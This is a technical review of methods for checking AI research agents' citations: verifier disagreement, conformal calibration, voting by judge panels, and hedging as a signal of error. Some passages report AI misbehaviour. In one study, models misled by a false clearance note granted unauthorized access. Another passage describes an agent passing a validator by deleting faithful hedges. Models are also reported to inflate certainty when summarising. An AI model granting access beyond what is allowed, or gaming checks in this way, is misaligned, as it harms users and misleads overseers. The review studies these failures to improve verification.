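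AttrScore-3B is a small model trained to judge whether a source supports a claim, and DeBERTa-NLI is an entailment model. The other three verifiers are GPT-4o with a judging prompt, OpenScholar's own citation check, and RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring answers based on retrieved text. Goo and colleagues first tested all five on 208 claim-source pairs from SciFact, of which human labelers marked 137 as supported and 71 as unsupported. In the table, recall is the share of supported pairs a verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs it rejects.

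| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore accepts most good citations but also 46% of the bad ones. DeBERTa-NLI accepts almost no bad citations, but it rejects three in four good ones.

The three verifiers that give a continuous score rank the pairs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, even though they seem to differ greatly in quality. They differ mainly in where they draw the line between supported and unsupported. Changing the prompt can also move that line. On 802 further SciFact pairs, AttrScore had a recall of 94% and a specificity of 48% with one prompt, and 87% and 72% with another.

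On the agents' answers, the stricter verifiers gave higher rates of unsupported citations. The lowest rate, 3%, came from AttrScore in the bare setting, while DeBERTa-NLI's rates were roughly 14% to 18%. Under each verifier, the pipelines had rates a few points higher than the bare setting, so the setting accounts for part of the range from 3% to 18%. On any one set of answers, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

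### Agreement on what to flag

Goo and colleagues also compared three of the verifiers on each of 300 sampled citations. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Pair of verifiers | Flags from each | Flags in common | Agreement on flags | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
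| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Agreement on flags is twice the number of citations that both verifiers flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two verifiers. For AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI, that is 18/66, or 0.27. Agreement on support is calculated the same way, using the citations that the verifiers accept.

Agreement on support would be high even by chance, because every verifier accepts most citations. If AttrScore's 13 flags and DeBERTa-NLI's 53 had been assigned at random, the two verifiers' agreement on support would still have been about 0.88.

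Agreement on flags is low partly because some verifiers are stricter than others. DeBERTa-NLI flags four times as many citations as AttrScore, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged all 13 of AttrScore's. It flagged nine of them, which suggests that the two often pick out the same citations but apply different thresholds. Strictness can't explain the low agreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flag similar numbers of citations but have only five in common. A reviewer who checked only AttrScore's flags would not see 15 of the 20 citations that GPT-4o flagged. The counts are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for that pair's agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

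### Why the benchmark can't explain the gap

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise in the unsupported rate to false rejections, citing the strict verifiers' low recall on SciFact, but that recall doesn't match how often DeBERTa-NLI rejected the agents' citations. On SciFact, it accepted 25% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 75% of the agents' citations, whatever the mix of supported and unsupported claims, but it flagged only 18%.

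A standard correction makes the same point for the other verifiers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for turning a judge's raw acceptance rate into an estimate of the true rate:

true share supported = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that accepts 80% of citations, the formula gives 0.5/0.6, so about 83% of the citations are supported. For DeBERTa-NLI it gives (0.823 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.248 + 0.972 − 1), or 361%, which is impossible. GPT-4o's figures give 226%, and AttrScore's give 114%, close enough to 100% that sampling error might explain it.

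The verifiers must therefore have made different kinds of errors on the agents' answers than on SciFact. This may be because an agent writes with the passage in its prompt and often stays close to the wording, which makes support easier to recognise. DeBERTa-NLI may still have rejected many good citations, as Goo and colleagues believe, but SciFact can't show how many. Measuring that would require human labels for the agents' own citations, which the study doesn't have. The true unsupported rate might be near 4%, near 18% or outside that range.

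Even with suitable error rates, the correction's variance grows as its denominator shrinks, in proportion to one over the denominator squared, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). DeBERTa-NLI's denominator is 0.22, so its variance is about 21 times what it would be with a denominator of 1. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two models, because the corrected scores can put the models in the wrong order if the judge errs more often on one model's writing than on the other's.

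### A threshold set from known errors

Goo and colleagues don't rely on any verifier's own cut-off. They set one from labelled examples, using a method called split conformal calibration. It starts with n citations that people have judged unsupported. The verifier gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The developer then chooses α, the share of unsupported citations that the check may miss, and computes

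k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the check flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

Suppose there are 25 labelled citations and α is 0.10. Then (25 + 1) × 0.9 is 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is the 24th-lowest score.

If a 26th unsupported citation comes from the same source as the other 25, nothing sets it apart from them in advance, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined order. The check flags it if it takes one of the lowest 24 places, so the probability of catching it is 24/26, or 92.3%. Rounding up keeps this figure from falling below 90%. Ties don't lower the probability, because the check also flags scores equal to the threshold.

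The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new unsupported citation could swap places with any of the labelled ones without changing the odds. The argument holds for a verifier of any quality and for scores with any distribution.

In 1,000 random trials with 25 labelled citations, this rule caught 92.2% of unsupported citations on average. A simpler rule, which set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the 25 scores, caught 84.8%. With 200 labelled citations, the two rules caught nearly the same share, 90.1% and 89.6%.

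The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled citations a developer might have drawn. With 25 labelled citations in each set, about 27% of sets produce a threshold that catches less than 90%, and the developer can't tell from the scores whether theirs is one of these. A 90% catch rate requires at least nine labelled citations, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the check has to flag everything. For a 98% catch rate, the minimum is 49.

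The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good citations the check flags. A verifier that scored citations at random would meet the 90% target by flagging about 90% of all citations. A better verifier reduces the amount of review without changing the guarantee. Because the three scored verifiers required similar amounts of review at equal catch rates, Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore, which runs on a single local graphics processor.

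A reader may care more about how many unsupported claims remain in the report after the check. *CiteGuard*, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, limits the share of unsupported claims among those it accepts. On two benchmarks it cut that share from 28–31% to below 10%, and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. A catch rate alone doesn't set such a limit, because the number of missed errors also depends on how many there were to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, a 90% catch rate leaves 10 of them in the report, but if 500 are unsupported it leaves 50. CiteGuard's limit also depends on exchangeability.

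### When the errors are harder than the examples

For calibration, Goo and colleagues used QASA, a set of questions and answers about research papers with human labels for the supporting passages. They made 1,375 unsupported pairs by combining answers with other passages from the same paper. These were easy for AttrScore to detect, with an average score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of such pairs in held-out data.

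At that threshold, people had few citations to review. The check flagged 2.5% of citations in the bare setting, 3.3% for OpenScholar and 6.1% for PaperQA2.

Citation errors in real reports can be much harder to spot. In SciFact's 71 unsupported pairs, for example, the passage is on topic but contradicts the claim. These pairs scored 0.50 on average, and many went undetected at the thresholds set on QASA.

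| Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that new errors resemble the labelled ones, and here they don't. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the same weakness in a related method for filtering claims. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level, especially when that level was high.

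To catch 90% of the SciFact errors, the check needs a threshold of 0.83, which flags about 46% of the agents' citations. SciFact passages that do support their claims also have an average AttrScore score of 0.83, so this threshold is bound to flag many good citations. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact pairs as close to the hardest case and expect real errors to fall between the QASA and SciFact sets in difficulty. A developer who calibrates on QASA and reviews a few citations in every hundred could therefore catch anywhere from 37% to 90% of the errors.

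Some of the difficulty comes from using one score for both pages that contradict a claim and pages that never mention it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead calibrates two sets of evidence for each claim, one supporting it and one refuting it, each with its own guarantee.

Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on errors from the system that the check will monitor, by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. This can't correct a threshold that is too low. The check flags only citations that score at or below the threshold, so the sample leaves out the errors that the check missed, and a new threshold computed from the sample can't be higher than the old one.

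A random sample of all citations would avoid this, but it requires far more labeling. If 5% of an agent's citations are unsupported, someone has to label about 500 citations to find 25 unsupported ones, and about 4,000 to find 200.

### Looking for a better source

A flagged sentence may be correct but cite the wrong source. Before sending it to a person, the system searches the other passages the agent retrieved. It picks the best match using BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and the verifier checks whether that passage supports the claim. If it does, the system changes the citation to that passage and leaves the sentence alone. Otherwise, it marks the citation as unverified.

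In one answer, a sentence about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information cited a passage stating only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found another retrieved passage, about attacks that test whether a record was in a model's training data, and the verifier accepted that passage.

On 1,375 QASA answers, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The two Gemma models did slightly better, at 74% and 76%, and the two Qwen models did worse, at 51% and 52%. When answers shared many words with the right passage, BM25 and the better Gemma model tied at 89%. In the quarter of answers with the least overlap, BM25 fell to 30% and the same Gemma model to 53%.

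These figures assume that a supporting passage exists. Goo and colleagues found that most of the flagged claims in the agents' actual answers had no support in any retrieved passage, so there was usually no correct passage to cite instead.

Even after the check catches an unsupported claim, the repair step can return it to the report with a citation to another page that doesn't support it. Word matching can propose a passage that contradicts the claim, and AttrScore, at its usual cut-off, accepted about half of SciFact's unsupported pairs. The conformal guarantee covers only the original flag, not the repair. Showing repaired citations to a reviewer would reduce this risk, and there should be few of them.

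### Different standards for the same citation

A verifier of this kind tests whether a source supports a claim, and Goo and colleagues ran a control to show that it doesn't measure whether the claim is true. They applied AttrScore to 843 items from PubMedQA, where the label records whether a medical study's conclusion is yes or no. Cohen's kappa between the verifier's verdicts and those labels was 0.02, barely above chance. A test of support is expected to score near zero here, but a broken verifier would too, so the result doesn't show that AttrScore judges support well.

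In other evaluations, "support" has a looser meaning. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents on tasks that include writing long, cited answers to computer-science questions. Many of the agents supply a quotation from each cited paper, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether the quotations support the claim. For citation recall, a claim scores 1 if its citations fully support it and include at least one supporting quotation. If the judge has only a paper's title, it is instructed to count the citation as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is probably relevant, and the claim scores 0.5.

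Suppose an agent claims that Marrowby halved its leaks and cites "Acoustic Sensors in Small Water Networks", with no quotation. The title is relevant, so the claim can get half a point even if the paper never mentions Marrowby or doesn't exist. The scoring doesn't check whether cited papers are real or whether the quotations appear in them. To limit this problem, Bragg and colleagues discarded the quotations from systems that had no access to real literature.

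*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) checked this judge against experts. When both assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. Hwang and colleagues had reformatted the reports from one system, Elicit, in a way that may have put the experts off. Without those reports, agreement rose to 75% on recall and 81% on precision.

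*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a different system from the ICML one, instead checks whether a human author would cite the same paper. Its test hides one citation in each of 130 excerpts from computer-science papers. An agent searches the literature and suggests a paper, which counts as correct if it matches the one the author cited. The best version was correct 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% that people achieved.

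This standard suits a tool that recommends references, but it can be wrong in both directions as a test of support. Authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims. They also choose one source where several would do, so a different suggestion may be just as good. When Choi and colleagues counted any suggestion that annotators accepted, the best version's score rose from 68.1% to 71.6%, and the score of a weaker version built on the model Kimi-K2 rose from 59.7% to 71.6%.

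The same Marrowby citation could therefore fail Goo and colleagues' check, get half a point in AstaBench and count as correct in CiteGuard.

### How much of the source the verifier reads

The amount of text a verifier reads can affect its results as much as how strictly it judges. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of each passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. An earlier version of their comparison truncated the passages for GPT-4o but not for the other verifiers, which would have made GPT-4o look stricter than it was.

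Choi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked GPT-4o to judge correct citations from published papers. It accepted 16% to 17% of them when it read only the abstract, and 36% to 38% when it read the full text. It accepted no wrong citations in either case. Choi and colleagues attributed its rejection of correct citations, even with the full text, to limited knowledge of the field and sensitivity to small differences in terminology.

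AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI can't process a long passage at once, so Goo and colleagues split it into overlapping windows of 600 characters, each starting 300 characters after the last. A claim passes if any one window supports it. This finds evidence anywhere in the passage, as long as it all falls within one window. If a biography gives George Harrison's date of birth at the start and the release date of "Wonderwall Music" several paragraphs later, no window contains both dates, and the correct claim that he was 25 when it came out fails. A longer passage also gives an unsupported claim more windows in which to pass by mistake.

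### Whether a jury of verifiers helps

When verifiers disagree, the result of a vote depends on the voting rule. Goo and colleagues' counts for 300 citations imply that a majority of the three verifiers would flag between 15 and 23, about as many as GPT-4o flags alone. Requiring all three to agree would leave at most five flags, while accepting a flag from any one of them would give between 62 and 66. The unsupported rate could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to about 22%, and we can't tell from the votes which rule is right. Goo and colleagues reject using verifiers as a jury because consensus can't replace human labels.

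Voting does improve accuracy when the voters make independent mistakes, but language models tend to make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 entailment questions to nine models from seven families and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

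effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than its best member. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

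Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. The models are also no longer current, but a jury would gain much from newer ones only if their mistakes were less similar, not just fewer.

A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, 4.5 points below the panel. But finding the best judge requires human labels, and once a developer has those, the best judge alone does about as well with a ninth of the calls.

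Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest of these models scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Judges from different model families also made correlated errors when they all received the same prompt.

When judges disagree about a claim, treating the disagreement as a warning may be more useful than taking a vote. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) lower a claim's score when models disagree about it, then use calibration to set the threshold for accepting claims. When they limited the expected share of false claims among those accepted to 2%, their method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. The method doesn't lower the score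 when the models all make the same mistake, so it still depends on calibration data that contain such mistakes.

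## Hedging phrases as a predictor of wrong answers

Unlike a verifier, a search for hedges needs only the report, and a simple program can do it almost instantly. The idea is that a model that writes "I think" or "possibly" is less sure of that sentence than of the ones around it, so a reviewer should look there first. This works only if hedges are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Most studies that have measured this found that they are, but the difference is usually small and most wrong answers contain no hedge at all. (Hedges are separate from the confidence that models state when asked, such as "80% sure".)

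### How a program finds hedges

The simplest hedge detector flags every sentence that contains a word from a list, such as "may", "might" or "possibly". It makes some predictable mistakes. In "Residents may collect a free sensor from the town hall", "may" expresses permission. In "The 2021 inquiry concluded that Marrowby's meters might have been faulty", the doubt is the inquiry's, and deleting "might" would misreport its conclusion. In "Marrowby, perhaps the driest town in the county, halved its leaks", "perhaps" applies only to the claim about dryness, not to the claim about leaks.

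The words that a hedge applies to are called its scope. In the 2010 shared task at CoNLL, a conference on language processing, research teams competed to detect hedges and their scope using the same data. A tagger trained on sentences in which people have marked the hedges can use the neighbouring words to tell whether "may" expresses permission or doubt. But a tagger trained on biology papers might do badly on news. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes hedge words as precise markers of uncertainty, but adds that detecting them depends heavily on the field.

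Word lists also miss many hedges. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, tested one on sentences from research papers, encyclopedias and news in which experts had marked the hedges. About 89% of its flags were correct, but it found only 66% of the hedged sentences. Three rounds of adding words from other annotated documents had raised that share from 47%, but it then stopped rising. A similar list for negation reached 94% after only three additions. Kwon attributes the difference to English having few ways to say "not" but no fixed set of ways to signal doubt. In another test, Kwon wrote some unusual phrasings and added forty terms to catch them. The list then found 92% of them, but only 14% of a new set of similarly unusual phrasings.

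A language model finds more hedges than a word list does because it isn't limited to listed phrases. Kwon gave a model one sentence at a time, asked whether the sentence contained a hedge, and discarded any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences, the model found 79% of the hedges and the word list found 62%. Nearly all the flags from both methods were correct.

Researchers also disagree about what a hedge is. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) counts "many", "often" and "approximately" as hedges. These words can limit a claim without expressing any doubt, as in "Sensors often pay for themselves." Two studies can therefore report very different rates of hedging for the same text.

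### Hedges in right and wrong answers

The most direct test comes from Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*. They registered their hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis plan before scoring any answers. Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, each answered 142 factual questions in two forms. The first form was complete, and the second left out the person or thing the question was about but kept the same correct answer. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

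Two of the researchers marked each answer right or wrong and coded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). They set aside replies that only asked for more information or declined to answer. That left 1,169 answers, and these counts follow from the published percentages:

| Wording | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
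|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge is a warning sign. Of the 200 hedged answers, 128 were wrong, compared with about 89 expected in a random sample of 200. But a reviewer who reread only the hedged answers would miss 390 of the 518 errors.

The AUROC shows how little a yes-or-no hedge flag separates the two groups. If someone draws one wrong answer and one right answer at random, only the wrong one has a hedge 22% of the time (0.247 × 0.889). In 70% of pairs, both have a hedge or neither does, and each of these ties counts as half. The total is 0.22 + 0.35, or 0.57. The same result comes from averaging the share of wrong answers with a hedge and the share of right answers without one:

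AUROC = (0.247 + 0.889) / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 because they used all three levels of wording. Separating out the assertive answers didn't help, because only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive and the share among right answers must have been even lower.

The models' wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% compared with 22.3%), a difference that chance could explain, even though a model that answers an incomplete question has to guess whom or what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

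These results depend on how the raters defined a hedge. At first they agreed poorly on whether an answer hedged (Cohen's kappa 0.498). They then reread the registered definitions and scored hedging again, as their plan allowed, and agreed on all 359 answers that both had rated. The second set of labels follows a narrow definition in which "likely" doesn't count as a hedge. A typical word list would include it, and might catch more errors or raise more false alarms.

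In a separate correction, an AI-assisted review moved 247 replies out of the right and wrong categories, because the raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Many such requests contain phrases like "I'm not sure which team", so leaving them marked as wrong would probably have made hedges look like a better predictor of error than they are.

The models were also instructed to be accurate and concise, which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super, so a detector that is somewhat useful with one model may be nearly useless with another.

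### When few answers contain a hedge

In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) found no relationship between hedging and errors. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each gave written answers to 1,365 questions about MRI physics and GE scanners. For every model, hedging predicted wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). The best model answered only 61% of the questions correctly, so there were many errors to detect.

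Radau concludes that hedging can't identify unreliable answers, but an AUROC of 0.50 could mean either that hedges are equally common in right and wrong answers or that they are so rare that nearly every pair is a tie. If 2% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones had a hedge, the AUROC would be (0.02 + 0.99)/2, or 0.505, even though hedges were twice as common in wrong answers. Radau doesn't report how often the models hedged or how the analysis identified hedges, so either explanation is possible. In both cases, the detector would miss most of the errors.

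*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) provides the missing breakdown for two other models. It describes a system that combines what a model knows with a retrieved text, and it groups the model's claims about what it knows by their wording:

| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: correct | Llama: claims | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| No such phrase | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
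| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

The wording follows accuracy closely for both models. If the bottom two rows count as hedges, 64% of Qwen's hedged claims were wrong, the same share as in Sadi and colleagues' study. But hedged claims accounted for only 14% of Qwen's errors, because two thirds of its claims had no marker of either kind. Llama hedged more, and its hedged claims accounted for 41% of its errors. Using all four rows as a risk score gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. This is better than flagging hedges alone, partly because expressions of confidence also help predict whether a claim is wrong.

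### Hedges in explanations

One study found a much stronger signal in models' written justifications for their decisions. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label teachers' actions in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student to give reasons. The models also wrote a short explanation for each label, which gave 30,300 explanations to compare with labels from trained educators.

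Tentative words such as "might" and "could", as counted by the standard text-analysis program LIWC, were significantly more common in explanations of wrong labels. The paper describes faulty explanations as five times more likely to rely on hedging. Words such as "think" and "realize" were also more common in explanations of wrong labels, while "because" and "therefore" were more common in explanations of correct ones.

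The two studies don't show whether doubt appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. Sadi and colleagues scored only answers and ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they would have missed such a signal. Ahtisham and colleagues studied short justifications written to accompany a label, and they don't assume that these show how the model chose the label.

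The task may matter more, because a model justifying a label has to connect what the teacher said to a definition, and a poor match may lead to vague or cautious wording. A one-line answer about Geronimo's tribe doesn't require that step. The length of the explanations isn't enough to explain this, since the study counted tentative words per 100 words.

Some of the tentative words may not express the model's own doubt. Ahtisham and colleagues illustrate uncertainty in a faulty explanation with one that describes a teacher clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The "might" seems to belong to the idea being discussed in class, and the model states its own label without hedging. If lessons with more tentative talk are also harder to label, tentative words would be linked to errors even if the model expressed no uncertainty.

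The study also trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its label was correct. It was right 81% of the time on explanations held out from training, but it used every word, not just hedges. Many of its best clues were specific to one label. For example, "verbatim" was a sign that a model had correctly identified a restatement. Such a classifier would need new training data for another task.

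The paper gives no AUROC for tentative words alone, so their value can't be compared directly with the 0.56 for answers. A direct comparison would require scoring hedges in the reasoning and in the answers separately, for the same models on the same questions.

### What "I think" means to a model

To treat some hedges as stronger warnings than others, for instance by reviewing "possibly" before "probably", a developer needs each phrase to stand for roughly the same level of confidence wherever a model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They checked whether a model uses a word like "perhaps" consistently, even if it doesn't use the word as people do.

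They first estimate a model's confidence in a sentence s by having it answer the same question K more times. A judge model counts how many of the new answers contradict the sentence:

conf(s) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / K

The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge E is the average confidence of the S sentences that contain it:

MIC(E) = [conf(s₁) + conf(s₂) + … + conf(s_S)] / S

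Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences while answering history questions, and K is 10. If one new answer contradicts the first sentence, three contradict the second and five contradict the third, the confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the MIC of "I think" is 0.7. If the model also writes "I think" in three sentences about medicine, and four, six and eight new answers contradict them, the MIC there is 0.4. A reader who had learned from the history answers that "I think" means fairly sure would trust the medical answers too much.

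Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and they analysed only hedges that appeared at least ten times. Another language model identified the hedges, and in a check of 300 samples it found every hedge with few false alarms. Sentences with no hedge formed a separate category. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement without unhedged sentences |
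|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The two error columns show the average distance between a hedge's MIC and the model's confidence in new sentences containing that hedge. For all 13 models, the error was larger when the new sentences came from a different task. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

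Ranking agreement measures how consistently a model's hedges keep the same order of confidence across datasets, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. Much of the high agreement seen in most models comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, agreement for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and only the smallest model in the table kept its ranking.

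For most models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. A scale that puts "possibly" below "probably" would need testing on each model and kind of task. The method also measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every new answer gets a confidence of 1.

### Hedges lost between the source and the claim

A missing hedge can itself be an error in a cited report. If a paper concludes that acoustic sensors "may reduce" leaks and the agent writes that they "reduce" leaks, the citation doesn't fully support the sentence. A hedge detector that checks only the report will miss this error because the agent's sentence contains no hedge.

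Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might drop the limits on who was studied, turn "was associated" into "is associated", or turn a finding into advice. With a simple prompt, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts. The net increase in broad conclusions was 26 to 73 percentage points for Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, depending on the prompt, and no more than 20 for the Claude models. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

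Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. The models are no longer current. The study didn't count dropped hedges, and many of the broadened conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests". A summary can keep its hedge and still claim too much, for instance by applying a result for one group of patients to everyone.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it. Five small or open models rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. A judge model then decided which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of paraphrased research findings, and in up to 75% when the model rewrote the finding as news. In radiology reports, it changed in 13% to 38% of cases. Most models raised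 certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though two of the five were about even on the research findings.

Larger models also changed how certain findings sounded. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, and made 32% sound more certain. An instruction to preserve certainty, added to two others about accuracy, reduced the overall rate of changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became almost equally common, but many individual sentences still had the wrong level of certainty.

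These percentages are less exact than they look because people disagree when they judge certainty. Agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did, so it is reasonable to use it to compare models.

Research agents often rewrite a finding several times before it reaches the report. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. For research findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

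Hedges also affect how downstream agents act on a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false note about the access rights of a user, Alice, and had them decide on her requests. When the note stated flatly that her clearance was "admin", all five granted unauthorized access on 81% of requests. When it said she was "probably" an admin, the rate was between 0% and 40%. Most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement.

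### Whether a support check notices the missing hedge

A verifier may wrongly accept "reduces" when the source has "may reduce", because the two sentences share nearly all their words and most of their meaning. The examples developers use for calibration may not prevent this mistake. Goo and colleagues, for instance, made their QASA errors by pairing answers with the wrong passages, and a threshold that catches those errors could easily miss a dropped "may".

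Measures of text similarity are a poor substitute for checking whether a model has preserved the certainty of its source. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise or simplify 1,200 clinical documents and tracked phrases such as "possible pneumonia". With a basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the conditions that still appeared in the new text. In about two cases in five, they stated the condition as definite. Yet BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, stayed at around 82% in every experimental setup. More than a third of the phrases stated that a condition was absent, so these figures cover more than hedges.

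A model that compares a note with its source can also miss a lost detail. *FACTWASH* examines the notes that AI systems store from conversations, which can lose a hedge, a date or the name of whoever made a claim. Kwon had two models judge 44 real notes, 20 of which had faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six of the faulty notes and Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. A set of fixed rules caught 19, but also flagged seven good notes. Haiku did better than the rules on notes with deliberately unusual phrasing, catching 24 of 26 while the rules caught 15. Kwon wrote the rules and the samples are small, but the results on real notes suggest that asking a model in general terms to compare two texts is not enough.

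More specific questions may work better. When Du, Lu and Qu showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a short extract and asked how certain it was about a condition, the model chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It had kept the original level in fewer than half of its rewrites, so it could often recognise a distinction that it failed to preserve. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question in its checklist for judging summaries about whether the summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests". A citation validator could include the same question for each claim-citation pair, and require the judge to quote the hedge from the source so that code can confirm it is there.

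Comparing each claim with its source is also safer than penalising every hedge in a report. If a validator returns each hedged sentence for revision, an agent can pass by deleting the hedge, which turns a faithful "may reduce" into an unsupported "reduces". A validator that compares the claim with the source accepts "may reduce" and flags "reduces".

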